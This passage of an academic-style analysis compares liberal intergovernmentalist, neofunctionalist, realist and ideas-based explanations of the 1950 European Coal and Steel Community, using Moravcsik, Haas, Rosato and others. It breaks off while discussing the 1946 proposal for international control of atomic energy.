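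If France gains by moving early, Germany gains by waiting, so why did Adenauer accept? He should have refused 40 if he was certain of getting 65 later, but the Allies had set no date for ending their controls. Suppose he saw a one in three chance that the controls would end soon, giving him 65, and a two in three chance that they would stay, leaving him with 20. Waiting would then be worth 35 on average, so he should take the 40. He should wait only if he thought the chance of getting 65 was above four in nine (about 44%), in which case France would have to offer him more.

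Adenauer had some reason for confidence, since the steel limit was already weakening and the Korean War made German steel more valuable to the Americans. This may help explain the better terms he got for the Ruhr companies in March 1951.

The model also fits Britain's refusal, since no division of the gains can bring in a country that expects to do better alone.

The example leaves out two important facts about 1950. First, governments were unsure what the pool was worth, whereas the example assumes that everyone knows. Schuman described his proposal as a leap in the dark, and British ministers refused to commit themselves partly because they could not judge its effects. Second, the Allies occupied West Germany, but the theory of Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig does not base the power of states on coercion. We could describe the occupation as lowering Germany's outside option and keep the arithmetic,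 but the terms would then depend partly on Allied power over West Germany as well as on how much each economy needed the other.

### Why France needed a binding institution

Suppose Germany accepts 40 in 1950 and the controls then end. Its outside option rises to 50, so it would do better by leaving the pool. It could also threaten to leave unless it got the new division of 35 and 65, and France would have to take the threat seriously. France could foresee this in 1950, so a simple promise to share coal would have been worth little, because Germany would be most tempted to break it once it was strong enough to do so.

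The original bargain lasts only if Germany faces a penalty for leaving of more than 10, the difference between 50 and 40. The treaty raised this penalty by giving members no right to withdraw for fifty years and by letting the High Authority ration German coal in a serious shortage. If Germany broke the treaty, it would also risk losing the equal status and the trust of its neighbours that Adenauer had joined to obtain.

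Germany also benefited from these restrictions. If it had been unable to bind itself, France would have had less reason to give up its controls, and Germany might not have obtained the deal.

France made a similar calculation in one of Moravcsik's own cases. De Gaulle disliked supranational institutions, but Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig note that in the 1960s he insisted on a centralised agricultural policy. He wanted to ensure that Germany complied and to lock in permanent funding at high prices before Britain could join.

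However, the High Authority enforced its rules so rarely that it is hard to tell whether the coal and steel commitment worked. Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig do not expect international bodies to have much coercive power. They think the strongest guarantee of compliance comes from within each country, as governments, courts and firms adapt to an agreement and come to prefer it. On that view, the Community could have succeeded without much enforcement.

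But an authority can also be quiet because it requires little of its members, and this fits the 1950s better. Firms and governments used secret discounts and subsidies, which they would not have needed if they had adapted to the common rules.

### What Rittberger adds about the institutions

Credible commitment explains why governments wanted an independent High Authority, but not why they added a Council and an Assembly. Rittberger (2001) argues that what governments wanted from the pool shaped how they judged its institutions. If their goals were economic, they calculated how each arrangement would affect their share of the benefits. If their goals concerned security or status, they could not be sure who would gain from a given rule, so they relied more on ideas about what was appropriate.

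The Dutch demand for a Council looks like economic calculation, since the Netherlands bought most of its coal and steel and had an interest in checking a body that could influence their prices. The equal number of Assembly seats for France, West Germany and Italy looks more like a matter of status, because Italy produced far less coal and steel than the other two.

The Assembly is harder for liberal intergovernmentalism to explain, because it could not pass laws and did little to make France or Germany keep its promises. In *Removing conceptual blinders*, Rittberger (2003) asked when concern about a "democratic deficit", meaning too little democratic control over a joint body, affects how governments design institutions. In *The historical origins of the EU's system of representation*, Rittberger (2009) found that the founders argued fiercely about how the Community should represent different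 interests. They would have had less to argue about if the institutions had served only to enforce a bargain.

Rittberger treats calculation and appropriateness as complementary. His approach keeps part of Moravcsik's account of institutions but applies it only to choices whose effects governments could predict. In 1950 governments often could not predict those effects.

### Few scholars apply the whole theory

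Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig call liberal intergovernmentalism a "baseline theory", the explanation that scholars try first and compare with others. Kleine and Pollack write in *Liberal Intergovernmentalism and Its Critics* that the 1993 article that introduced it caused a great stir among scholars of the European Union. That article and the 1998 book have been cited thousands of times.

Jupille and Parsons checked how scholars had used the theory. They took the first thousand works that Google Scholar listed as citing the article, and the first thousand citing the book, and sorted them by how much of the theory each applied. Only four applied all three stages to evidence. Parsons wrote three of these, and he found the theory's account of preferences so wrong that he did not examine the later stages closely. The fourth also mostly contradicted the theory. Many other works tested part of it,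 usually the bargaining, but none mainly confirmed it.

The survey suggests that the evidence for the full theory comes mostly from Moravcsik's own work. But Parsons is a long-standing critic of the theory, and he and Jupille sorted the works themselves, so another reader might have classified some differently. A theory can also be correct even if few people test it. Historians have questioned some of Moravcsik's evidence. Van der Harst reports that Melissa Pine found Moravcsik's use of primary sources impressionistic, although she also thought his work had stimulated useful research.

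Jupille and Parsons also argue that Moravcsik's claims have become looser over time. In his 1998 book, he held that commercial interests were the main force behind integration. In *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy*, a critique of Ernst Haas's rival theory, Moravcsik (2005) denied that his position was essentially that economic issues dominate political ones.

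If liberal intergovernmentalism holds that governments mainly serve commercial interests, the French steelmakers' opposition to the pool in 1950 is strong evidence against it. If the theory allows preferences about anything connected with the issue, French fear of German steel fits, but so would almost any other motive for controlling steel.

Jupille and Parsons want to keep a stricter version of the theory that can fail, because scholars learn from its failures. Moravcsik thought that economic preferences alone would probably have given Europe a free trade area with some common rules. A strict version would therefore probably predict something weaker than the pool in 1950, such as a long-term coal contract or another steel cartel. The difference between that prediction and the High Authority would show how much is left for other motives to explain.

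### Which of the seven conditions does the theory predict?

Moravcsik did not list conditions for pooling an industry, but several of the seven follow from his theory.

| Condition | Does the theory predict it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expiring advantage | Yes | A state whose outside option is getting worse should seek an early and binding deal |
| 2. Compensation for the stronger side | Yes | No state will accept less than it could get alone |
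| 3. Mutual dependence | Partly | Both sides must gain, but neither has to control an input that the other needs |
| 4. Outside sponsor | No | Governments should be able to reach a deal themselves |
| 5. Countable industry | Yes | Governments cannot enforce a promise if they cannot tell when someone breaks it |
| 6. Power over the owners | No | Owners influence governments, so a government should rarely need to overrule them |
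| 7. Limits on what is given up | Partly | Governments keep more control where they can foresee large losses |

The theory does not settle how limited a pool should be, because limits make it easier to join but can weaken the commitment. If Germany could have left the pool as soon as the Allied controls ended, France would have gained little from the treaty. The six instead limited their potential losses through the pool's narrow scope and a Council that could block production quotas, while a fifty-year term with no right to withdraw made it hard to leave.

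An outside sponsor can still matter if it changes the members' alternatives to an agreement. The Americans changed France's alternatives by preparing to lift the limits on German steel, and Germany's by keeping the power to break up the Ruhr companies.

The theory has more trouble explaining how governments overruled the owners. It implies that governments will rarely pool an industry against the wishes of the firms that own it, but France proposed the pool over its steelmakers' objections, and Adenauer accepted rules that the Ruhr companies had fought. If the theory is right about most other cases, joint control should usually fail when the owners resist, unless something as unusual as the occupation of Germany helps governments overrule them.

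## How does neofunctionalism explain the pool, and were its predictions right?

Neofunctionalism, like liberal intergovernmentalism, starts with interest groups, but it mostly explains how a joint authority grows after governments create it. Its founder, Ernst Haas, paid less attention to why they create one. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he used the Coal and Steel Community's first years as a case study of how a political community can form across national borders.

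Monnet hoped that a pool in one sector would lead to European unity, and Haas tried to explain how that could happen. Haas borrowed from David Mitrany, who thought that international organisations with practical tasks could do more for peace than grand political schemes. As Niemann and Schmitter explain in *Neofunctionalism*, Mitrany did not tie such organisations to any particular territory. Haas concentrated on regions and gave a larger role to organised interests and the organisations' own officials.

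### Groups that wanted different things

In Haas's account, each group worked out what it stood to gain or lose, so groups with very different aims could support the same treaty. He did not think that governments had mainly been trying to balance a military threat. Nor did he give most of the credit to believers in European unity, writing in a line that Moravcsik quotes that "Good Europeans" were "not the main creators of the regional community".

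*German Businessmen and Union Leaders and the Schuman Plan* (Kriesberg, 1960) reports interviews from 1956 and 1957 in which German coal and steel leaders recalled their original hopes and fears.

- German managers hoped for an end to the Ruhr Authority and the steel limits, a freer economic policy and contact with colleagues abroad. They feared the modernised French steelworks, action against cartels and central direction of the economy.
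- German union leaders hoped for better working conditions, higher living standards and better relations with management. They feared that employers would dominate the new body, and that it would rule out nationalisation and make German reunification harder.

According to Alter and Steinberg, firms elsewhere wanted the kinds of concessions their governments sought in the treaty talks, such as German coal for France and time to adjust for Belgium and Italy. Haas also thought the groups most concerned with an issue had the most influence over it, so a proposal did not need majority public support.

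This account fits the negotiations and ratification better than it fits the original proposal, which France made over its steelmakers' objections. Realists, who explain international politics by the power and interests of states, trace the founding more simply to France's wish to control Germany and Germany's wish to return to the international stage, as Diez and Wiener note in *Introducing the Mosaic of Integration Theory*. Niemann and Schmitter think it somewhat unfair to criticise neofunctionalism for not explaining how integration starts, since that was not its main subject, but they accept that the criticism has some force because Haas wanted a general theory.

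### How spillover works

Haas defined political integration as a process in which political actors in several countries shift their loyalties, expectations and activities towards a new centre that has, or claims, authority over the existing states. This would create a new political community on top of the old ones. For example, a Belgian union leader could stay loyal to Belgium but would also look to the High Authority for help and come to care whether it succeeded.

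Spillover is the claim that integration in one sector creates pressure for integration in others. Functional spillover occurs when a joint policy for one sector cannot work properly without a joint policy for a linked sector. Political spillover comes from interest groups and national officials, who get used to seeking joint solutions, and from the joint body's own staff, who press for a bigger role. Moravcsik uses "political spillover" for the staff's efforts, whereas Niemann and Schmitter use it for the shift among interest groups and national officials and call the staff's efforts "cultivated" spillover.

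For coal and steel, the process could run like this:

1. Governments pool coal and steel but keep their own transport policies.
2. Railways go on charging rates that favour local producers. This acts as a hidden subsidy, so the common market does not work as promised.
3. Firms that lose sales complain to the joint institutions as well as to their own governments. German steelmakers, for instance, fought a five-year legal battle over Italy's failure to publish its trucking rates.
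4. The High Authority's officials propose a joint transport policy, which would also add to their own powers. They look for a package that gives every government something in return for what it concedes.
5. Governments accept, because refusing would put the benefits they already have at risk. Joint transport then causes problems in other areas, perhaps fuel taxes, and the process begins again.

In neofunctionalism, integration can advance even if nobody wants a united Europe. Haas described it as happening "by indirection, by trial and error, by miscalculation". His central claim was that earlier steps cause later ones. If governments instead integrated further because of outside changes, such as new patterns of trade, they might have done so without the coal and steel pool.

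### What Haas predicted and what happened

Haas at first wrote that the progression from a common market to an economic union and then a political union was "automatic". He expected a political community before the end of the twelve-year transition set by the 1957 Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community. In *International Integration* (1961), he described the nation-state as "in full retreat in Europe". Niemann and Schmitter think critics have made too much of his deadline, since neofunctionalists had dropped such claims by the early 1960s.

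| Prediction | What happened | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring sectors would follow coal and steel | Governments refused a transport community, and joint work on atomic energy achieved little | No |
| Integration would spread to the whole economy | The six agreed on a general common market in 1957 | Yes, but perhaps for other reasons |
| Joint institutions would gain authority | The new Commission had weaker powers than the High Authority, while the Court became stronger | Only for the Court |
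| Groups that had opposed the pool would come to support it | German union leaders did, while some managers cooled | Partly |
| Loyalties would shift to the new centre | Firms and governments used the Community when it suited them | No |
| A political community would exist by about 1970 | France forced its partners to accept a national veto in 1966 | No |

### Why a common market and not more pools?

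Monnet expected the next steps to come in heavily regulated sectors such as transport and atomic power. After France rejected a joint army in 1954, the six turned to a common market for goods in general. Monnet opposed the customs union at its centre so strongly that, according to Moravcsik, he repeatedly begged Adenauer and the Belgian and Dutch ministers Paul-Henri Spaak and Johan Willem Beyen to drop it.

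Haas counted the common market as spillover from coal and steel. His book covers the years up to 1957, so he was explaining a decision that governments had already taken, not predicting it.

Moravcsik instead attributes the governments' co-operation to changes in trade. Before the war, industrial countries had largely exchanged manufactures for raw materials from poorer ones. Afterwards they increasingly sold similar manufactured goods to each other, and most of this change was complete well before the Community finished removing its tariffs. Exporters therefore had reasons to want open markets with or without a coal and steel pool. Haas considered this possibility in one paragraph, five pages from the end of a 527-page book. He admitted that the governments' positions matched their economic interests, but argued in a single sentence that they co-operated because they felt more "engaged"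 with each other.

The common market's institutions also fit Haas's theory poorly. The High Authority could, with the Council's assent, withhold payments from a government that broke the rules. Under the Treaty of Rome, the Commission could only take such a government to court, where judges could only declare that it had failed to meet its obligations. Haas responded by widening the meaning of "supranational" to cover any further integration, even when it reduced central authority. Moravcsik objects that under this definition any continued integration would confirm the theory.

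The coal and steel experience did influence what came next, but partly as a warning. Many of the German managers Kriesberg interviewed wanted further steps towards European union but said that nobody should set up another institution with a powerful High Authority. Their experience had made them want wider integration with a weaker executive, which is roughly what the Treaty of Rome created. Haas, by contrast, had expected scope and authority to grow together.

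### Did anyone's loyalties shift?

Haas reported as his chief finding that industries which had opposed integration changed their minds once they saw that a joint authority could solve common problems more easily. Kriesberg's interviews test this by comparing managers and union leaders from the same industries. Of the eleven union leaders whose views he could classify, eight had moved from opposition to support and three had supported the Community throughout. Of sixteen business leaders, eight had been and generally remained favourable, two had stayed opposed, five had become less approving and only one had become more approving.

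These numbers are small, and people do not always remember accurately what they thought six years earlier, but Kriesberg's explanation is convincing. Seats on the Consultative Committee let union leaders influence international economic policy for the first time. The High Authority paid for miners' housing, and its studies found that German workers lived less well than workers in most of the other member countries, which helped the unions in wage talks. Managers had to share power they already had. They complained about forms, regulations and a new authority supervising them, and the benefits they valued most, such as the end of the steel limits, needed no further action from the High Authority.

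Kriesberg also found that the people most active in the Community's committees viewed it most favourably. National union leaders were more favourable than local ones, and business association officials more so than their members. Some of this is self-selection, but unions and associations had not chosen these people for their views on the Community. Listening to French complaints apparently made German ones seem less special, which is the kind of learning Haas expected.

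Union leaders had warmed to the Community, however, without shifting their loyalties to it. People can approve of an institution because it is useful to them without becoming loyal to it. When Kriesberg asked his interviewees to choose between a West Germany united with Western Europe and a neutral, reunified Germany, union leaders usually chose reunification, while business leaders tended to choose Western Europe, some of them shamefacedly.

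Later events support the same conclusion. Alter and Steinberg count 226 coal and steel cases at the Court between 1953 and 1963, with an average of 31 a year from 1958. The average fell to 5.5 a year from 1964 to 1969, perhaps because the High Authority was making few decisions worth contesting. During the steel quotas of the 1980s, a strong European steel association bargained with the Commission, as Haas had hoped, and many observers expected more joint management to follow. Alter and Steinberg think that the firms that asked for help again in the 1990s wanted public support, as they always had. They conclude that there was never a constituency for integration itself, only for or against particular policies.

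### A framework, or a theory?

Moravcsik thinks neofunctionalism's structure is a bigger problem than its failed forecasts. He calls it a framework because its parts do not depend on each other. Someone can accept that producers shape government policy but deny that officials like Monnet draw governments into commitments they did not want. This is roughly Moravcsik's own view, so he thinks testing neofunctionalism as a whole cannot settle much.

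Moravcsik also objects to how neofunctionalists revised the theory. When integration slowed in the 1960s, they added new terms. "Spillback" meant that governments withdrew from earlier commitments, and "spill-around" meant that they set up separate intergovernmental bodies. With enough of these terms, the theory can fit almost any outcome. Neofunctionalists also blamed setbacks on outside forces such as nationalism, but still assumed that progress came from the integration process itself. He says scholars criticised the theory whenever integration stagnated and rediscovered it whenever integration advanced.

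Moravcsik is defending a rival theory, and others have made a similar complaint about his own claims. *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* (Rosamond 2005) argues that critics have read Haas too narrowly. By the early 1960s, Haas was setting out background conditions for spillover, including industrial economies, strong interest groups and parties that competed democratically. He later pointed out that neofunctionalists had correctly predicted that integration would not readily take hold in Latin America, where these conditions were weaker.

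This is a fair reply to the charge that any outcome fits the theory. But it does not explain why integration stalled among the six, which were still industrial democracies in 1965. Haas answered that de Gaulle was a "dramatic" political actor of a kind absent when the Community began. That may be true, but a theory that predicts automatic progress should not depend on who is president of France.

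Haas criticized his own theory more harshly than many of his critics did. In 1968 he regretted having neglected national feeling. In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, Haas (1976) wrote that theories of regional integration were "becoming obsolescent". He argued that governments no longer reliably put regional partners ahead of outsiders or made policy mainly in small, separate steps, and he thought Europe was unlikely ever to settle on a "final" set of institutions. In 2004, after others had revised the theory, he judged it "no longer obsolescent".

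The revised versions of neofunctionalism drop the claim that spillover is automatic. Niemann argues that functional pressure works only if the people involved find it compelling. His best case is the free movement of people inside the European Union. A government that stops checking passports at its internal borders has to rely on its neighbours' checks at the external ones, which gives it a strong reason to want common rules on visas and asylum. Moravcsik, writing in 2005, replied that governments still made nearly all the important decisions on immigration.

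### What later treaties took from the Treaty of Paris

The best evidence for Haas comes from the institutions. According to Alter and Steinberg, negotiators used the Treaty of Paris as a template when they wrote the Treaty of Rome. The Council, the Court, an assembly and an independent executive all reappeared, with changes to their powers.

The most important inheritance was the preliminary ruling. If a case in a national court depends on a question of Community law, the judge can refer the question to the European Court and apply the answer. Alter and Steinberg describe the negotiators as transferring this procedure wholesale, but the negotiators also extended it. Under Article 41 of the 1951 treaty, national courts could ask only whether a decision by the High Authority or the Council was valid. Under the Treaty of Rome, they could also ask what Community law meant.

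The Court used such questions to establish that Community law overrides national law and that individuals can rely on it in their own courts. Governments had not planned this, so it is evidence for unintended growth. Even Moravcsik accepts that research on the Court has consistently supported neofunctionalist claims. He adds that the circumstances were unusual, with independent national courts that had reasons to co-operate, judges who favoured integration, many businesses with money at stake, and governments that could not respond quickly.

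The carry-over supports Haas only in part. The negotiators copied the institutions deliberately and weakened the executive in the process. Haas expected success to encourage more integration, but Alter and Steinberg suggest that the High Authority's failures also helped. Governments had seen that the Council could control the High Authority, most clearly when they refused its coal plan in 1959, and that nobody would enforce rules that governments did not want enforced. This may have made further integration easier to accept.

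### Which designs can grow?

Neofunctionalism does little to identify when rivals will start to pool an industry. Kriesberg, whose evidence partly supports Haas, thought that further integration would still depend largely on what had produced the Community, including American and Soviet policy and politics within the six countries. On the seven conditions, the theory offers nothing to counter the evidence that France acted because its advantage was expiring.

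The theory is more useful for judging which joint bodies might gain authority later. The Court's authority grew because private firms and citizens could bring cases that governments might have preferred to avoid. A body that hears only from governments lacks this source of work. The union leaders' change of mind suggests that a joint body also needs supporters other than the owners, because owners lose freedom under supervision, while other groups may gain influence. This matters for the sixth condition, power over the owners, because Haas's mechanism could not be relied on to win over the managers.

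The seventh condition is that there are limits on what states give up. A narrow scope makes a treaty easier to sign, but if Haas was right, it also creates problems that only a wider treaty can solve. Kriesberg noticed that the Community's defenders answered complaints by blaming the limits on its powers, which made further integration look like the obvious remedy. A government that expected this pressure to integrate further might refuse even a narrow pool. The six could have been less worried after 1952, because they had seen how easily they could stop the process.

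Haas's background conditions further limit where his theory applies. Spillover needs lobbies, unions and parties that are free to press their governments for more integration. Rival states without such groups could still sign a treaty if it served their interests, but the theory gives no reason to expect their joint body to grow beyond the treaty's terms.

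## Did security fears, American pressure or ideas matter more?

French steelmakers opposed the pool, so their lobbying cannot explain why France proposed it. Some scholars instead attribute the proposal to fear of the Soviet Union or Germany, to American power, or to the beliefs of the few people in Paris who made the decision.

### Balancing the Soviet Union

In *Europe United*, Rosato (2011) argues that the six states pooled their industries to balance against the Soviet Union while keeping France and West Germany equal in power. He is a realist who thinks states can never be sure of each other's intentions, so they watch each other's power.

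Rosato's theory has three steps. First, when a rival is too strong for any state to face alone, the weaker states have to combine. Second, an ordinary alliance is not enough against an overwhelming rival because separate armies and economies waste resources, so the allies need a central authority. Third, the balance of power within the group determines who controls that authority. A much stronger member would take it over, but evenly matched members have to share control, which Rosato calls integration.

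He measured power by averaging military strength (soldiers and spending) with economic strength (steel and energy). In 1950 the Soviet Union had about six times the power of France, but less than twice the combined power of the six states.

French leaders also doubted that the Americans would stay to protect them. De Gaulle told the American ambassador in November 1945 that American soldiers would soon leave Europe. When a senator asked whether the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 would require a permanent American force in Europe, Acheson answered with "a clear and absolute no".

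Rosato's best evidence comes from Bonn, where Adenauer told his cabinet on the day of Schuman's announcement that the Soviet threat was the overriding concern. Adenauer had feared Soviet domination since at least 1946. Rosato also quotes a letter in which Monnet told Schuman that Europe could not go on depending almost entirely on American strength, and that only a federation would let it face the dangers ahead.

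Rosato attributes Britain's refusal to the English Channel, which made Britain safer and let it leave the continental states to give up their sovereignty and contain the Soviet Union. British officials did think about war. Two days after Schuman's announcement, the Ministry of Defence warned that a supranational authority might close British plants as uneconomic, leaving Britain reliant on supplies from a continent that an enemy could quickly overrun.

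### Why balance the Red Army with coal?

Several scholars challenged this argument in letters to the journal *International Security* (Krotz, Maher and colleagues, 2012). Ulrich Krotz and Richard Maher asked whether anyone would try balancing "the Soviet Union with coal, common market regulations, and cows". Mark Sheetz and Jean-Yves Haine asked why states that faced a military threat would integrate their economies but leave their armies separate. Rosato replied that coal and steel were the basis of military power, and that the six states did sign a treaty for a joint army, which France later rejected.

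His figures suggest a further problem. His estimate of the six states' combined military strength in 1950 assumes that West Germany made the same military effort per person as France. West Germany had no army until 1955, and pooling coal and steel did not create one. On his economic measure, the six together were ahead of the Soviet Union before they pooled anything. Pooling could add to their economic strength only by making their industries more efficient, and the High Authority did little to achieve that.

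Fear of Soviet power also does not easily explain the weak enforcement of the treaty. On Rosato's measure, the Soviet advantage over the six was 1.9 to 1 in 1950 and 1.8 to 1 in 1959, when the governments refused to let the High Authority limit coal production. If that fear held the pool together, the governments had about as much reason to support the pool in 1959 as in 1950. Rosato could answer that by then the Americans had shown they would stay in Europe, but this makes American policy the cause of the change.

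Monnet's memorandum of 3 May 1950 also fits poorly with the idea that he was trying to build a counterweight to the Red Army. He warned against arming West Germans, and most of his economic argument concerns German steel.

### Binding Germany

Joseph Grieco, another American realist, offered a different security explanation in the 1990s while studying why France and other countries wanted a monetary union with Germany. He argued that when weaker states have to work with a stronger partner, they look for rules that give them a say in its decisions, because otherwise it will dominate them. Applied to 1950, his argument implies that France wanted a High Authority to gain a voice in how Germans ran the Ruhr.

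French officials had made almost the same argument before Monnet did. Rosato quotes several of their papers:

- In November 1948 Jacques-Camille Paris, who ran the foreign ministry's European office, and Romain Gary, a diplomat better known as a novelist, proposed combining French and German coal and steel in joint companies under a public authority.
- In December Pierre de Leusse, head of the German section, recommended a European steel pool with contractual links "which would bind them as well as us". He wanted France to act quickly, before the balance of forces shifted against it.
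- In April 1950 François Seydoux, by then in charge of the European office, argued for a supranational authority so that Germany would never recover complete independence.

Rosato thinks these papers support his view because the officials wanted to keep France and Germany level inside a strong Western coalition. He and Grieco disagree about whether France was Germany's equal in 1950 or was becoming the weaker partner. Rosato points out that the division of Germany had cut its population from between 1.5 and 2 times that of France to less than 1.2 times. But his economic figures for these years, based on steel and electricity, show France falling behind.

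| Year | Soviet economic power relative to France | Soviet economic power relative to West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 2.4 times | 3.4 times |
| 1948 | 2.4 times | 2.6 times |
| 1949 | 2.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 1950 | 3.0 times | 2.1 times |

Dividing one column by the other gives a rough comparison. France was about 40% ahead of West Germany in 1947 and about 30% behind by 1950. West Germany overtook France between 1948 and 1949, around the time French officials began to write about a steel pool. This fits Grieco's argument better than Rosato's and is more evidence that France had an expiring advantage.

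Rosato objects that if France had mainly wanted to contain Germany, it could have imposed a punitive treaty or put the Ruhr under international control without giving up any sovereignty. But the Americans and the British had already blocked the harsher options and were preparing to abolish the Ruhr Authority.

Weak enforcement is a problem for Grieco's argument too, because a pool meant to bind Germany should at least have revived the stalled break-up of the Ruhr companies. His argument holds up better if France mainly wanted a seat on a body that made decisions about German steel. France got that seat, and could value it even if the High Authority made few decisions.

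### What the Americans did

The fourth condition is an outside sponsor, a stronger power that can press for a deal, pay for it or protect the states that sign it. The United States did some of each.

American officials had suggested something like the pool well before Acheson asked Schuman to take the lead on Germany. In February 1948 Lewis Douglas, the American ambassador in London, suggested replacing international control of the Ruhr with a regime that also covered similar industrial regions elsewhere in Western Europe. The French replied that the idea deserved serious consideration. The Americans were not a party to the treaty negotiations, but Leucht shows that they worked through informal networks of officials, lawyers and academics on both sides of the Atlantic.

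American pressure largely explains when France acted, but the Americans did not decide what it would offer.

American money had a less direct effect. Congress provided about $13 billion in Marshall aid between 1948 and 1952, some of which helped finance the Monnet Plan for rebuilding France. Washington expected the governments that received aid to co-operate, and they set up an organisation of sixteen states to do so, but each government could refuse a decision. Monnet thought it an illusion that sixteen sovereign nations would co-operate effectively, and he wanted to replace this kind of institution. The United States lent the High Authority $100 million in 1954, after the six had already created it.

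American protection probably mattered more. Some historians call the United States Western Europe's pacifier, because its presence let old enemies co-operate without fearing each other. Rosato accepts that no experiment in European unity was possible without an American guarantee, but he thinks it gave governments an opportunity rather than a motive.

Norrin Ripsman, writing alongside Krotz and colleagues, gives military protection a larger role. French generals had thought since 1948 that the West needed German soldiers, but French politicians did not accept this until the autumn of 1954, after the United States and Britain had committed troops to the continent. Ripsman calls American participation the "glue" of European security co-operation.

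His evidence concerns German rearmament, which came after the pool. In May 1950 France had the year-old North Atlantic Treaty, but it let each ally choose how to respond to an attack. The occupation protected France more, because Allied forces were still in West Germany and could have stopped it from rearming if the pool had failed. France therefore took a smaller risk than it would have with a fully independent neighbour. The occupation also gave McCloy the authority to settle the dispute over the Ruhr companies.

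American pressure did not always succeed, however. The United States wanted Britain to take a leading part in European integration, and Britain refused. The United States also pressed much harder for a joint European army than it had for the coal and steel pool. In December 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that Washington might have to make an "agonizing reappraisal" of its policy if the army treaty failed. The French Assembly rejected the treaty eight months later. The treaty involved the same six countries as the coal and steel pool, so American pressure alone cannot have been enough to produce a pool.

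### Would another French minister have done the same?

Many early supporters of European unity hoped to move beyond the nation-state. Walter Lipgens, the German historian who pioneered the study of European integration in the 1960s, traced the Community to ideas that spread through the wartime resistance movements. Leucht objects that Lipgens never showed how those ideas became government policy.

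It is hard to prove that an idea caused a decision, because leaders can present their interests as ideals. To address this problem, Parsons looked for French leaders in similar positions who disagreed about Europe. If France's geography, economy or security determined its policy, two ministers from the same party who read the same reports should usually have wanted the same thing. If they disagreed, the circumstances they shared cannot explain why.

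He found that the French elite was split, but not by party, ministry or economic interest. Some leaders wanted ordinary alliances and agreements between governments. Others wanted a broad but loose grouping that included Britain. A third group wanted supranational institutions, even if only a few countries joined.

Parsons then argued that one group came to set policy because French governments depended on coalitions formed mostly over domestic issues, which left a foreign minister some freedom to follow his own views on Europe. Schuman could propose the pool because he was foreign minister.

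The clearest comparison is between Schuman and Bidault. They belonged to the same Christian Democratic party and sat in the same cabinet in May 1950, and Schuman had succeeded Bidault as foreign minister in 1948. Yet Bidault later said he would not have adopted the plan, because he objected to the High Authority. His statement is strong evidence that French interests alone did not dictate the proposal. But it is one man's recollection, and he had quarrelled with de Gaulle and much of his own party by the time he wrote his memoirs.

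Rosato quotes Gaullists to show that fear of the Soviet Union created wide support for a centralised Europe. In July 1949, for example, the Gaullist deputy René Capitant told the National Assembly that Europe's only salvation lay in restricting national sovereignty. But the Gaullists voted against the treaty in 1951. Rosato acknowledges that French politicians used words such as "federation", "confederation" and "union" interchangeably, so speeches in favour of unity are weak evidence that the speakers would have accepted the pool. Rosato's book attacks Moravcsik's theory, and Moravcsik calls the book an example of poor qualitative method.

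Rosato responds that the founders were not trying to abolish the nation-state. He finds only two prominent figures who clearly reasoned that way, the former French prime minister Léon Blum and Monnet in a note of 1943. He is probably right about most of the others, but Parsons's case can hold without that motive. Two ministers might both want only to make France safer, yet one might favour a supranational authority and the other an alliance because they disagree about which institutions work. The result would then depend on which of them was in charge.

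The more serious objection is that ideas may only affect the choice among deals that interests already allow. Parsons's method can explain why Schuman and Bidault differed, but it is little help in assessing causes that affected both. Either man would have had to respond to the rise of German steel and the end of the Ruhr Authority. The foreign ministry papers strengthen this objection because they show that several officials had reached similar conclusions independently of Monnet. If Schuman had been out of office, someone else might have picked up their proposals. On the other hand, those proposals had circulated for eighteen months before Schuman acted.

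### Where the explanations disagree

These accounts overlap, and most scholars accept some part of each. But they lead us to expect different things in the record.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the Soviet Union | French planners worry most about Soviet power, and members support the pool for as long as the threat lasts | Adenauer worried most about Soviet power, but the French papers closest to the decision dwell on German steel, and members neglected the rules |
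| Binding Germany | France acts as Germany pulls ahead, and asks for a say over the Ruhr | Both happened, but France got little restraint on the Ruhr companies |
| American power | French policy changes when American policy does, and other American schemes succeed too | The first happened, but the joint army failed |
| Ideas | Leaders in the same position disagree, and policy depends on who holds office | Schuman and Bidault disagreed, but several officials agreed on a pool without Monnet's help |

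The archives support the view that fear of Germany was France's main security motive. The Soviet threat affected French policy mostly through American policy, as Ripsman argues. The Americans wanted to rebuild the German economy to contain communism, and this revived French fears of Germany. Adenauer faced the Soviet threat more directly, so Rosato's account works better for West Germany than for France.

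American policy best explains why France acted in May 1950. If the Americans had been willing to keep the steel limits and the Ruhr Authority, France would have had much less reason to offer Germany equality. Ideas mattered most in shaping the form of the offer. A different foreign minister would probably still have proposed some kind of association with Germany, but might well have left each government with a veto. None of the seven conditions covers who holds office, so all of them could be met and a pool could still fail because the wrong minister was in charge.

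## Which conditions separate the pools that formed from those that failed?

In 1950 France had an expiring advantage, an American sponsor, an industry that officials could measure and a neighbour under occupation. Because these were all present at once, the coal and steel case alone cannot show which mattered. Other attempts to share a strategic industry can help, because if a pool formed and lasted without one of the seven conditions, that condition is not necessary.

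Two attempts failed. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own atomic energy, and from 1950 to 1954 the six founders of the Coal and Steel Community tried to create a joint army. Euratom (civil atomic energy), Urenco (uranium enrichment) and Intelsat (satellite communications) lasted for decades but required much less of their members.

### Atomic energy, 1946: an international owner

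In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world could control atomic energy. The committee included John McCloy, who negotiated with Adenauer over the Ruhr companies five years later. It gave the detailed work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. One of them was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb.

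The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, then gave up on inspection as the main safeguard. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, gave several reasons:

- Much of the work for a power station is the same as the work for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions.
- A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as on instruments.
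- Inspectors could not look for a factory if they had never heard of the principle behind it.
- Few good scientists would want to spend their careers searching for bad faith.
- A government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

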